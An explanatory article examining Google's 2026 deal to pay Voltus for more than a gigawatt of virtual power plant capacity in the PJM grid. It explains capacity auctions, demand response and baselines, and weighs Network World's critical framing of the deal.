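# Criticism of Google's Deal to Pay PJM Homes and Businesses to Use Less Power for Its Data Centers

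## How PJM pays for capacity, and what a virtual power plant is

PJM Interconnection runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, serving about 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC. It also runs the region's wholesale electricity markets. In October 2026, Google agreed to pay California-based Voltus to assemble more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of "virtual power plant" capacity from homes and businesses in PJM that will cut their demand when the grid is short of power. Howland (2026) reported in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* that people in the industry saw such contracts as a turning point for small, scattered energy resources. The technology publication Network World and the planning news site Planetizen were more critical. The deal and the objections to it both concern capacity, which PJM's markets price separately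 from energy.

### Energy and capacity

Energy is the electricity that a customer uses over time. Capacity is the ability to supply power, or to cut demand, at a given moment. A clothes dryer that draws 5 kilowatts uses 5 kilowatt-hours of energy in an hour. A refrigerator that draws 0.1 kilowatts on average takes about two days to use the same amount. While the dryer runs, the grid must have 50 times as much capacity ready for it as for the refrigerator. Grid operators measure capacity in megawatts (MW, 1,000 kilowatts each) and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh).

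Supply has to match demand at every moment, and grids can store only a little electricity. A grid therefore needs enough capacity for its peak, the few hours a year when demand is highest. PJM's January load forecast (2026) implies that customers would use about 856,000 gigawatt-hours in 2026, an average of roughly 98,000 MW. The same forecast put the summer peak at about 156,400 MW, or 60% more. Air conditioning largely drives that peak, according to ReliabilityFirst, the body that oversees grid reliability in much of the region. Some of the plants that meet this extra demand run for only a small part of the year, and their owners need income for the rest of it.

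### The capacity auction

Power plants earn part of their income by selling energy at prices that change with grid conditions. S&P Global reported that the day-ahead price at PJM's main western trading hub reached a summer record of $479.27 per MWh during a heat wave in July 2026. PJM also pays for promises to be available, through a capacity auction, so that it doesn't have to rely on such price spikes to keep enough plants in business.

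The sellers are owners of power plants and batteries, along with companies that offer cuts in demand. Each winning seller commits its capacity for a "delivery year" that runs from June to May. PJM normally holds the auction about three years before the delivery year, but it has recently compressed the schedule and held the latest auction about 23 months ahead.

To decide how much capacity to buy, PJM starts with the forecast peak and adds a reserve large enough that a capacity shortage should force it to cut customers off no more than once in ten years. It counts each resource at its accredited capacity, the number of megawatts PJM credits it with after allowing for how dependable it is when the risk is highest. For 2028/29, PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) put the forecast peak at 165,954 MW, but the requirement was only 156,013 MW because it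 is measured in accredited megawatts. PJM credits the average megawatt of installed equipment with about 0.78 MW, so the target was about 199,000 MW of installed capacity, or 20% above the peak.

PJM sets the price by taking the cheapest offers first and comparing them with a demand curve, on which the price rises as capacity becomes scarcer. All sellers in an area whose offers are accepted receive the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. At $325, a resource with 1 MW of accredited capacity earns $118,625 over the year, whether or not PJM needs it.

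Load-serving entities, the utilities and retailers that must secure enough capacity for their customers, pay for it. They pay the auction price only for capacity they have not covered by owning plants or signing contracts in advance. They then recover the money from customers, usually within the rate that a household pays for each kilowatt-hour. At $325 per MW-day, each kilowatt that a household draws at the peak costs its supplier roughly $119 a year, compared with under $11 at the 2024/25 price. PJM (2026) stresses that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which also include energy and transmission, and that wholesale costs are only part of a retail bill. Large users feel the change more directly. Utility Dive quoted an estimate from Peter Cavan of Unison Energy that a 10-MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge would rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000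 in 2028.

The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives PJM's estimate of the price without the cap.

| Delivery year | Price ($/MW-day) | Did a cap set the price? | Estimated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | No | – |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | No | – |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | Yes | 388.57 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | Yes | 529.80 |
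| 2028/29 | 325.00 | Yes | 554.72 |

After the ninefold price jump for 2025/26, PJM agreed a temporary price cap and floor with the governors of its states and with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets. All three auctions since then have cleared at the cap. The latest price fell slightly because the cap was lower, not because supply had caught up with demand. That auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its requirement, up from 6,516 MW in the previous auction. PJM says the shortfall means slimmer reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

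PJM's estimate for 2028/29 also shows how little spare capacity sellers had to offer. Without the cap, the total value of the capacity sold would have risen from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion, but PJM would have obtained only about 77 MW more. The simulation reuses the offers that sellers made under the cap, and some might have offered more without it. Still, in the short run, a higher price mostly increases what existing sellers are paid. New supply has to come from elsewhere, and one possible source is customers who have not yet sold their flexibility.

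PJM has scheduled the next auction, for 2029/30, for December 2026, with a cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91.

### The peak and the forecast

*Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid* (St. John, 2026), Canary Media's account of the Google deal, gives PJM's recent peak as 162.6 GW. This is close to the load PJM measured late in the afternoon of July 2, 2026, after it had called on customers to cut their demand. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), a presentation given a week later, puts the instantaneous peak at 162,713 MW and the "unrestricted" peak, before any such reductions, at 168,158 MW. Both figures are preliminary. The unrestricted peak is the better measure of how much power customers wanted, and it is an all-time record for PJM. The previous record was 165,563 MW, set in August 2006, according to *Heat Wave Drives Near Record Load in PJM* (FactSet,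 2026).

That afternoon illustrates why PJM wants a reserve. In May, it had expected a summer peak of about 156,400 MW. PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) listed about 180,200 MW of generation to meet that peak, plus 7,800 MW of contracted cuts in demand. At the July 2 peak, demand was well above the forecast and 18,363 MW of generation was out of service.

St. John also reports PJM's forecast that data centers and other large users will add 30 to 34 GW of demand by the early 2030s. PJM makes such forecasts by discounting the demand that utilities report. It keeps no queue of its own for large customers. It relies on load-serving entities to report them, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). For near-term years, PJM looks for firm commitments, and it now requires utilities to ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests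 elsewhere. The analysis company Modo Energy found that utilities had requested roughly 60 GW for 2030 and that PJM had accepted 34 GW.

Even after that discount, the January 2026 forecast has the summer peak growing 3.6% a year to 222,106 MW in 2036, which is 65,733 MW more than in 2026. In 2021, PJM had forecast growth of 0.3% a year, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*.

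Newer figures are mixed. In August PJM told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. By November, utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, cited analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who thought PJM might now need only 630 MW from a special purchase of capacity that it had first sized at 6,800 MW. State ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor have asked PJM to postpone the December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast, because consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*. PJM will publish its next forecast in January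 2027. Until then, 30 to 34 GW remains a reasonable working figure for the early 2030s, though the utilities' revisions suggest that the figures for nearer years may be lower.

### Demand response, aggregators and virtual power plants

Demand response means paying customers to use less grid power when the grid is strained. A factory might pause a furnace, and a household might let its rooms warm by a few degrees. An event is a period when enrolled customers have to cut their use.

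PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) describes two ways PJM pays for demand response. Under "load management," customers commit in advance to cutting their electricity use, receive capacity payments and must deliver the cuts when PJM calls. Under "economic" demand response, they offer cuts when the price of energy makes it worthwhile. Of the two, only load management can count toward PJM's capacity requirement. About 7,000 MW of demand response cleared in the latest auction, roughly 5% of the total supply. Howland's report on the Google deal put demand response revenue in PJM at $523.6 million in 2025, up 240% in a year.

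A household can usually offer only a kilowatt or so, far too little to sell in a wholesale market. An aggregator therefore enrolls many customers, coordinates their cuts and passes on payment. Voltus is an aggregator that, according to St. John, already manages more than 9 GW of such capacity across the country.

A virtual power plant (VPP) is a group of batteries, thermostats and other flexible loads that software coordinates so the grid can count on them together. If the software cuts use by 1 kilowatt in each of 1,000 homes, the group provides 1 MW. The term overlaps heavily with demand response, and writers often use the two loosely. But a VPP can do somewhat more, because a battery can send power out as well as reduce what its owner draws. Heatmap's *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) describes VPPs as able to cut, shift or supply electricity,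 and cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of 37.5 GW across roughly 2,000 VPPs in North America. The use of VPPs to supply electricity has barely begun in PJM's capacity auction. The latest auction was the first open to a category that covers small generators on local distribution lines as well as demand response, and PJM received no offers in it.

A cut in demand can count as capacity because it helps balance the grid just as added generation does. If demand is about to reach 1,000 MW and the available plants can produce only 999 MW, the operator can restore the balance with one more megawatt of generation or one less megawatt of demand. PJM therefore lets demand response compete with power plants in the same auction, for the same price. Sellers offered 7,714 MW of demand response for 2028/29, which PJM accredited at 7,017 MW, or about 91%. That is a higher rate than the 79%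 given to the benchmark new power plant that PJM uses in setting its prices.

Cutting electricity use is not fully equivalent to generating power, partly because a meter can't directly measure electricity that a customer did not use. PJM has to compare the customer's actual use with a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used if it had not been asked to cut back, and this takes time and judgment. After PJM activated about 6,000 MW of demand response on July 2, the American Public Power Association reported that an official preliminary peak figure would have to wait for a 60-day period in which PJM would work out how those customers had performed.

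PJM buys capacity for the whole year, but an air conditioner that is off in January can't cut its power use then. A summer-only offer therefore clears the auction only if PJM matches it with a winter-only offer from another seller. In the latest auction, PJM matched all 330 MW of summer-only demand response this way.

The largest difference is in energy. A 1-MW plant running all year produces 8,760 MWh. A 1-MW cut that lasts four hours and happens ten times a year avoids 40 MWh, and part of that use just moves to later, for example when air conditioners work harder after an event to cool the house again. Modo Energy notes that data centers use power at a nearly constant rate around the clock. A VPP can free up capacity for a data center when the grid is strained, but power plants still have to generate almost all of the energy the data center uses over the year.

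## What Google and Voltus agreed, and how a power cut-back would work

Voltus began offering this kind of capacity to data center companies in September 2025, when it launched Bring Your Own Capacity with the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure. Data center companies pay Voltus to find flexible capacity among other electricity customers in the region where they need power. The data center can keep running as usual. Voltus's chief executive, Dana Guernsey, told Latitude Media that the product would help data centers bridge a capacity gap lasting until the early 2030s, and that the first of these VPPs would start up in 2027.

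### The June and October agreements

Google became the first named customer on June 2, 2026. Voltus (2026) announced a three-year agreement to assemble up to 100 MW of accredited capacity in PJM each year from batteries, smart thermostats and other flexible equipment. Voltus appears to have agreed to maintain up to 100 MW rather than add that much each year, because Google's *We’ve signed a first-of-its-kind agreement with Voltus* gave up to 100 MW as the size of the whole agreement. Households, commercial buildings and industrial sites can take part, according to Utility Dive's *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant* (2026).

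The companies announced the much larger expansion on October 22, but reports differ on whether its roughly 1 GW is the new total or an addition to the 100 MW from June. Fazal (2026), in *Renewables news*, described an expansion "to approximately 1,070 MW," and Pattanaik (2026), in *Google and Voltus expand virtual power plant to 1GW in PJM*, gave a rounded total of 1 GW. Stan (2026), in *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM*, cited the companies' press release in reporting that the deal adds 1,070 MW to the original 100 MW. Heatmap also described it as "another" gigawatt. Google's own description of a tenfold expansion fits either reading, since 1,070 MW is 10.7 times the original 100 MW. The evidence better supports reading the 1,070 MW as an addition, for a total of 1,170 MW.

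According to Heatmap, the companies plan to add the new capacity over three or four years and bring the first of the flexible power online in 2027. St. John wrote that Google had not shared a timeline for the full gigawatt, so "three or four years" is probably a target rather than a fixed schedule. Guernsey told Heatmap that the initial phase was already oversubscribed.

The October deal also extends the commitment through 2040, well beyond the gap that Guernsey described in 2025. She told St. John that Voltus is asking its customers to commit for the same period, whereas PJM's auction buys capacity for one delivery year at a time. Guernsey argued that a decade or more of contracted income could justify an investment such as a battery, and that Google could show utilities and state regulators that the capacity would last. But some factories will close and many households will move before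 2040, so Voltus will probably have to keep recruiting replacements.

Google has also committed to using only carbon-free capacity, which rules out fossil-fueled backup generators. This condition matters most for businesses. A factory that starts a diesel generator takes less power from the grid without using less electricity, and its utility meter shows the same drop as if it had paused production. Voltus will therefore need more than ordinary meter readings to enforce the condition. Batteries that charge from the grid store its mix of power, and natural gas and coal plants account for 64% of the capacity that PJM has secured for 2028/29. "Carbon-free" therefore describes the equipment that responds during an event, but the electricity stored in a battery may have come from fossil fuels.

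The expansion was Google's second large power deal that month. On October 6, Google signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation for 890 MW of nuclear power, as Stan reported. A nuclear plant, unlike a VPP, supplies energy around the clock.

### How the money and the capacity move

Google pays Voltus to create and run the VPP. Voltus keeps a share and passes the rest to the participating homes and businesses as direct payments or credits on their electricity bills.

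The capacity moves from the participants to Voltus, which delivers it to a load-serving entity, according to Latitude Media. Suppose a new data center raises the capacity a utility must secure from 5,000 MW to 5,100 MW. If Voltus delivers 100 MW of accredited capacity to that utility, the utility still has to find only 5,000 MW elsewhere. This does not guarantee that other customers' bills stay the same, because the effect on their bills also depends on whether the capacity is additional.

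Google and Voltus negotiated their contract privately, outside the capacity auction. PJM now encourages similar long-term contracts. On June 9, a week after the first Google agreement, it began matching large customers with companies that can supply new generation, storage or cuts in demand, often for ten years or more. It left buyers and sellers free to make their own arrangements.

In *What Google's virtual power plant in PJM says about the race* (Trabish, 2026), Guernsey compares these contracts to the power purchase agreements that helped wind and solar farms expand. In such an agreement, a buyer commits to paying for a project's electricity for many years, and the developer can use that promised income to raise money for construction. A virtual power plant requires less construction, but Voltus still has to recruit customers and, in some cases, help them install batteries.

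The resemblance mattered to Google, according to Caroline Golin, its former head of global energy. She said on the podcast *Open Circuit* that other providers had needed Google's help to find customers. Voltus was also the only provider in the region willing to absorb the "accreditation risk," Latitude Media reported. This is the risk that PJM will credit a resource with fewer megawatts than the seller promised, leaving someone to pay the difference.

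That risk is real because PJM revises its ratings for each auction. The rating for demand response falls from 91% in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* to 90% in its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. (ELCC stands for "effective load carrying capability," the basis of PJM's accreditation.) To supply 1,070 MW of accredited capacity, Voltus would need pledges of about 1,176 MW at 91% and 1,189 MW at 90%, a difference of 13 MW. The ratings could move much further in either direction through 2040.

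### An event, step by step

Voltus and Google have described the cut-backs only in outline. The following example uses invented but realistic numbers to show how a home with a smart thermostat, a home with a battery, and a factory might take part in a four-hour cut-back on a hot weekday afternoon.

Each participant first enrolls and pledges a cut. The home with the thermostat pledges 1 kW from its air conditioner. The second home has a battery that stores 12 kWh. The battery may be able to deliver 5 kW, but at that rate it would run out in less than two and a half hours, so the household pledges the 3 kW it can sustain for all four hours. The factory pledges 1,000 kW after its managers work out which machines they can pause without ruining a batch. Homes may join through another company. Voltus had focused on commercial and industrial customers, but in February 2026 it formed a partnership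 with the energy retailer Octopus Energy that added groups of household devices, according to Latitude Media.

The companies say Voltus will signal participants to use less power when the grid is under strain, not when a particular Google data center needs more power. For the capacity to count toward PJM's requirement as load management, PJM must be able to call for the cut, and Voltus would then relay the call to participants. Hot afternoons are the obvious time for an event, but events could also come at other times. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings* notes that FERC has accepted a change removing the fixed "performance window" for demand response, the set hours in which customers had to be ready.

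Each site then makes its cut in a different way:

- In the first home, software raises the thermostat's setting by a few degrees. The air conditioner runs less often and the rooms slowly warm up. If the household uses an override to restore the old setting, most of the cut disappears.
- In the second home, the battery takes over from the grid. The lights and the air conditioner work as before. The battery recharges later, ideally overnight when demand is low.
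- At the factory, staff or an automatic system pause some of the machines. Under Google's carbon-free condition, the factory can't keep them running on a diesel generator instead.

Voltus has said that the adjustments to individual devices "go unnoticed by the end user." This is easy to believe for the battery, but whether people notice a thermostat adjustment depends on how well the house holds its temperature, how long the event lasts and who is at home. A manufacturer that stops a production line will notice, and will want to be paid enough to cover the lost output.

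Measuring each site's cut after the event requires a baseline, which is commonly the site's average use during the same hours on recent, similar days. If the first home used an average of 3 kW on those afternoons and 2 kW during the event, its measured cut is 1 kW.

| | Home with thermostat | Home with battery | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 kW | 3 kW | 4,000 kW |
| Grid power used during the event | 2 kW | 0 kW | 3,000 kW |
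| Measured cut | 1 kW | 3 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Grid energy avoided over four hours | 4 kWh | 12 kWh | 4,000 kWh |
| Yearly value at the latest auction price, before Voltus's share | $108 | $324 | $108,000 |

A simple average of recent use sets the first home's baseline too low on unusually hot days, when PJM is most likely to need help. If the home would have used 3.4 kW on such a day, its true cut is 1.4 kW, and the simple average misses more than a quarter of it. Analysts can correct for the heat by scaling the baseline to match the home's use earlier that day. But participants who expect an event can then inflate their results by turning up the air conditioning beforehand, which raises the baseline and makes the later drop look larger.

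Some households already run their batteries every evening to avoid high evening rates, so their baseline will already be low and an event will produce little further reduction. If a factory had already planned to shut a line for maintenance that afternoon, a baseline averaged from normal working days would count the shutdown as a cut. Some demand response contracts avoid part of this problem by setting a ceiling on the factory's power use during an event, so the test is whether it stayed below the ceiling.

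Grouping many homes reduces some of these errors but not others. Suppose that the baselines for 1,000 homes are each typically off by 1 kW, and that the errors are independent. Some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Their total grows only with the square root of the number of homes, to about 32 kW, or around 3% of a combined cut of 1,000 kW. If a heat wave instead makes every baseline too low by 0.4 kW, the errors add up to 400 kW. An aggregator can therefore measure a large group more reliably than a single home, as long as its method isn't biased.

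Demand response programs can pay customers for each kilowatt-hour they cut, for being available to cut, or for both. Howland reported that 88% of PJM's demand response revenue in 2025 came from emergency demand response, in which customers stand ready to use less power when the grid is short. Google and Voltus haven't published their formula for paying participants.

### What one kilowatt is worth

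PJM's latest auction price gives a rough idea of what a participant's flexibility could earn. At $325 per MW-day, or $0.325 per kilowatt per day, and with the 91% rating, a pledged cut of 1 kW is worth:

$0.325 × 365 × 0.91 = $107.95 per year

This is the value before Voltus takes its share. If Voltus kept 30%, for example, the household would receive about $76 a year, or a little over $6 a month. If the same household used a battery to cut 3 kW, it would receive about $227 a year. These figures illustrate the market value of capacity, and the rate in the Google deal could be higher or lower.

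What a household earns per kWh depends on the number of events as well as the annual payment. If it cuts its use by 1 kW during ten four-hour events a year, it saves 40 kWh, so a $108 payment comes to $2.70 per kWh. That is more than five times the record summer price that PJM's western hub reached in July. If the contract pays only for availability, the household would earn the same $108 in a year with no events.

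The value could also change substantially from year to year. At the 90% rating for 2029/30, a 1-kW pledge would be worth between $60 and $111 a year under the next auction's price floor and cap. Without the cap, the same pledge would have been worth about $184 a year in most places at the latest auction, and up to $258 in the Chicago region. The uncapped price there would have reached $776.69 per MW-day, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

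A private contract doesn't have to follow the auction price, and Google has reasons to pay more. It wants capacity through 2040, from carbon-free sources, and from a seller that takes on the accreditation risk. But participants and Voltus may accept a lower price in return for many years of steady income.

A battery's value also depends on how PJM classifies it. The calculation above treats the battery as demand response, because it reduces what the home takes from the grid. PJM rates storage separately, and for 2028/29 it credits a four-hour battery with only 59% of its power. At that rating, one kilowatt would be worth about $70 a year. Voltus therefore has an incentive to register home batteries as demand response where the rules allow.

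### What the companies have not disclosed

The price Google will pay is the largest gap in the public record. At the latest auction price, 1,070 MW of accredited capacity would be worth about $127 million a year, or about a quarter of all demand response revenue in PJM in 2025, but Google's payments could be quite different. It is also unclear whether Voltus will collect auction revenue for the same megawatts. If it does, Google might need to pay only the difference between that revenue and an agreed price, as buyers do in many contracts for wind and solar power.

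The companies also haven't said how much of the capacity will come from homes and how much from businesses. To supply 1,070 MW of accredited capacity, Voltus would need nearly 1.2 million households pledging 1 kW each, or fewer than 1,200 factories pledging 1 MW each. St. John described the program as drawing on "thousands of homes and businesses." Ten thousand homes at 1 kW each would supply less than 1% of the total, so businesses and batteries will have to provide nearly all of it unless far more households enroll than that phrase suggests.

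Google has not named the data centers that the capacity will support or said how much of any site's demand it will offset, so the load-serving entities that will receive the capacity are also unknown. PJM had proposed that new data centers either bring their own capacity or be cut off in emergencies, but FERC rejected the plan in October because it interfered with the states' authority over retail utilities. No such rule therefore requires Google to buy the capacity or to match each data center with a set of participants.

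Location matters because power lines can carry only a limited amount of electricity between parts of PJM. The higher uncapped price in the Chicago region suggests that capacity was scarcer there than elsewhere. A cut in demand near Chicago might do little for a data center in northern Virginia if the lines between them were already full. Until Google identifies the data centers and Voltus shows where its participants are, outsiders can't check whether the new capacity will be where Google's demand is growing.

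## Network World's objection: paying people to turn off appliances

On October 23, the day after Google and Voltus announced the expansion, Network World published *Google will pay you to use less power*, a two-minute news brief that had first appeared in its sister publication Computerworld. Cooter (2026) objected to the name "virtual power plant." The subheading opens with Google's statement that it is building such a plant, continues "but it's really just paying people to turn off their appliances," and ends "so others can use that electricity instead."

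Editors often write headlines and subheadings, so these words may not be Cooter's own. They are much more pointed than the article, in which Cooter explains that the plant is "virtual in the sense that it doesn't generate any electricity itself." It pools flexible capacity for use at peak times. Some of that capacity can come from batteries, and the rest comes from customers who agree to use less power for a while. Factories can pause production, and an operator can adjust "tens of thousands of smart thermostats at once." Cooter adds that this in effect moves customers' power use to a time of lower demand.

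Cooter also calls the deal a "PR coup" for Google, because new data centers are pushing up electricity prices. In some areas they strain local infrastructure, which raises utilities' costs and pushes prices up further. Cooter gives no figures for these effects.

On October 26, LampLighter (2026), in *Google Will Pay People to Use Less Electricity*, a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, used the subheading word for word as the summary of the story. LampLighter also pasted in Cooter's explanation of "virtual," but then complained that Google was telling people they had to use less power so that it could drain the grid. The complaint left out the payment and the participants' choice to enroll. One commenter is weak evidence of how most readers took the article, but it is easy to misread the deal this way from the subheading alone.

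### How other headlines described the deal

The New York Times had run a similar but more carefully worded headline on October 22, "To Make Way for Data Centers, Google Will Pay Others to Use Less Power," which Planetizen's *To power data centers, Google seeks autonomous control* (2026) reproduces. "Make way" suggests room on the grid, which is close to what capacity means, while "use that electricity instead" suggests that energy passes from one customer to another.

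The Times headline also has no equivalent of "really just," a phrase that implies Google had presented the payments as something grander. Google described them openly in June, when it wrote that Voltus would use batteries and thermostats "to reduce energy demand when the grid needs it" and would pay the homes and businesses that took part. PJM's *Demand Response* page likewise describes a voluntary program that pays customers to use less electricity when PJM asks.

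The trade press made the opposite choice. Howland, Pattanaik, Heatmap, St. John and Stan all have "virtual power plant" in their headlines, and none of those headlines mentions that anyone will use less power. Someone who read only the headlines could reasonably picture a construction project. But Stan's subheading explains that homes and businesses will be paid to cut their use, "with Google footing the bill," and St. John opens by explaining that flexible customers will help "free up space on the grid" for Google's data centers.

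The trade reporters and Cooter agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the headline should feature the capacity Google gets or the cuts that produce it. Cooter's subheading goes further than the Times did by implying that the project is not really a power plant, that it consists of people turning off appliances, and that others then use the electricity those people gave up.

### Whether it is a power plant

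Cooter is right that the project generates no electricity. A battery only returns what it took in earlier, minus some losses. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reported in *US data centre power goes distributed* that the home solar and battery company Sunrun has agreed to support Voltus's Bring Your Own Capacity programs, so some participants may own solar panels. But existing panels would produce their electricity with or without the deal.

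Whether the name misleads depends on what a reader expects a power plant to do. Plants sell PJM several services besides energy. *Load Management and PRD Review*, a PJM presentation (Langbein, 2026), lists five services: capacity, energy, two kinds of reserve that PJM can call on within 10 or 30 minutes, and regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance. Demand response is eligible to sell all five. Langbein describes it as competing "to provide (or reduce need for)" these services, and the phrase in parentheses supports most of Cooter's point.

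For capacity, the comparison with a power plant is fair. An opinion piece in RTO Insider, a trade publication about grid operators, argued that "Capacity is Capacity," so if a data center can meet a requirement by buying capacity from a generator, it should also be able to meet it by buying demand response. PJM's auction already lets generators and demand response compete, after adjusting each for how dependable it is.

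The name "virtual power plant" (VPP) and headlines about a "1 GW" plant are misleading about how much energy is involved. Google's other large deal in October was for 890 MW of nuclear power, which will produce about 7,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh, 1,000 MWh each) a year if it runs at full output 90% of the time. If PJM calls on all 1,070 MW of the VPP for 50 hours a year, the VPP will reduce demand by 53.5 GWh in those hours. On these assumptions, the nuclear deal involves about 130 times as much energy, even though the VPP is larger in megawatts.

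A VPP made up of thermostats and paused machines provides no extra electricity, but this is easy to misunderstand. Planetizen's summary, for example, said Voltus expected to "reliably provide Google with plenty of extra electricity when needed."

A better comparison is with a peaking plant, which stands idle for most of the year and earns much of its income by being available. But a gas-fired peaking plant can usually run for another few hours if its owner buys more fuel. A home battery runs out, and a household whose rooms have been warming since lunchtime may not accept another evening without full air conditioning.

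The objection is stronger as a criticism of the credit Google takes for the deal. Ellen Zuckerman, who leads Google's energy market development in the Americas, presented the expansion as part of an effort "to actively bring our own capacity to the grids that serve us." A critic could answer that Google is adding round-the-clock demand to a grid that is short of power plants, and that this deal adds no plant. That is true of the deal, but Google also obtains power in other ways, including through the nuclear agreement.

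Ava Community Energy's *Google Virtual Power Plant Offers New Path for Data Centers* (2026) supports VPPs but concludes that the expected demand from AI is too large for them to meet. It reports that Google used 30.8 million MWh of electricity in 2024, double its use four years earlier. That total averages about 3,500 MW over the year. Within PJM, 1,070 MW is about 3% of the 30 to 34 GW that the grid operator expects data centers and other large users to add by the early 2030s.

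### Thermostats, batteries and factories

"Turn off their appliances" poorly describes the equipment that Cooter lists. A smart thermostat makes an air conditioner run less often, and a battery lets a household keep everything on. A factory may switch machines off, but few people would call an industrial furnace an appliance. Planetizen quotes Brad Plumer of the Times, who wrote that many of the reductions "could occur automatically," so people in many homes might not turn anything off by hand.

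Some customers in PJM's existing program start generators on their own premises instead of reducing their use. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity, July 2 and 3, 2026* (2026) classes this group as emergency demand response. Google's carbon-free condition keeps fossil-fueled generators out of its VPP, so Cooter's description is a little more accurate for this deal than for demand response in general.

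Most readers will picture households, especially as the version of the headline that appears in search results and shared links begins "Google will pay you." If "people" is read generously to include companies, and "appliances" to mean any equipment that uses electricity, the claim fits factories well and thermostats partly.

Households are unlikely to supply most of the capacity. If Cooter's "tens of thousands" of thermostats means 50,000 homes, and each thermostat cuts demand by 1 kW, they would supply 50 MW, less than 5% of the 1,070 MW total. The real cut per thermostat depends on the air conditioner, the weather and how many people override the change. The table shows how many sites would be needed if a single type of participant supplied the whole total.

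| Type of participant | Assumed cut per site | Sites needed for 1,070 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Home with a smart thermostat | 1 kW | 1,070,000 |
| Home with a battery | 3 kW | about 357,000 |
| Mid-sized business | 214 kW | 5,000 |
| Large factory | 1,000 kW | 1,070 |

These counts leave out PJM's accreditation rating, which would raise them by about a tenth. PJM's territory has 67 million people, or about 27 million households if the average household has 2.5 members. Voltus would have to enroll roughly one in 25 of those households to rely on thermostats alone, or twice as many if each home cut its use by half a kilowatt.

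Descriptions of the program mention "thousands" of homes and businesses. If 5,000 sites supplied the full reduction, each would have to cut 214 kW on average. Only a business could cut that much, because it equals the entire load of 71 homes drawing 3 kW each.

The current market also suggests a larger role for businesses than for households. RTO Insider has described residential demand response in PJM as "just a fraction of the market now." Voltus and the data-access group Mission:data have argued that PJM can't make more use of households because customers' data is hard to get. The Sunrun agreement suggests that Voltus wants to enlist more households, and home batteries would help because each one can offer more than a thermostat.

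Google and Voltus haven't published the mix of homes and businesses, so the conclusion that businesses supply most of the capacity is an inference. Even if it is right, nearly all the participants could be households. If Voltus enrolled 50,000 homes with thermostats, 50,000 homes with batteries and about 4,100 businesses that cut 214 kW each, the homes would make up 96% of the participants but supply only 19% of the capacity. Such a program could accurately be described as mainly homes or mainly businesses, depending on whether one counts participants or capacity.

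A manufacturer can work out what an afternoon's lost production is worth and refuse an offer that doesn't cover it. A household is less likely to know in advance how uncomfortable an afternoon with less air conditioning will be, and those afternoons will tend to fall on the hottest days. The objection about people going without therefore applies best to the thermostat part of the program, which is probably small.

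### When others use the electricity instead

The last part of the subheading is about energy, so its accuracy depends on how many hours a year the cuts last. Suppose again that all 1,070 MW responds for 50 hours, and that Google runs data centers with a constant demand of 1,070 MW:

Cuts by participants: 1,070 MW × 50 hours = 53,500 MWh, or 53.5 GWh

Use by data centers: 1,070 MW × 8,760 hours = 9,373,200 MWh, or about 9,373 GWh

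The cuts come to about 0.6% of the electricity the data centers use. This share is 50 hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it doesn't depend on the size of the deal.

Fifty hours is probably a high estimate by recent standards. PJM initiated six load management events in summer 2025, according to its review of the year, carried by PA Environment Daily (2026). If each had lasted four hours and involved every participant, the total would have been 24 hours, or 0.3% of the year. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity, May 18 and 19, 2026* (2026) shows that it used demand response again before the July 2026 heat wave. Even 100 hours would be only 1.1% of the year.

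Participants also shift much of this energy use to another time instead of giving it up. A factory may make up the lost production at night. A household with a battery draws slightly more from the grid overall than it would have without the event, because charging and discharging waste some electricity. These customers mostly give up the right to use the grid at a particular time.

For most of the year, then, "instead" is wrong. On a mild night in April, many of PJM's plants are idle or running below full output. If a data center needs another megawatt-hour, one of them generates it and nobody has to use less. People can reasonably object to that too, for example because of the fuel the plant may burn, but the data center isn't taking electricity away from a household.

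During a shortage, the claim is much closer to the truth. When every available plant is at full output, another megawatt-hour for one customer has to come from imports, storage or another customer using less. PJM came close to this situation on July 2, 2026, when outages left it with roughly 161,800 MW of generation before any imports, and demand would have passed 168,000 MW without cuts. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026), a PJM presentation, reports that PJM served the load reliably. It also lists emergency orders from the US Department of Energy covering emissions and backup generation.

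Even then, no electricity passes from a participant to Google. A cut relieves the part of the grid around it, and every customer there benefits from the lower risk of a blackout. The data center is the real beneficiary if a utility agrees to serve it only because the VPP has supplied the missing capacity. In that case, the participants are making room for it. If Google would have connected the same data centers anyway, Voltus's participants are reducing a strain that everyone would otherwise have faced. Outsiders can't tell which is true until Google names the data centers.

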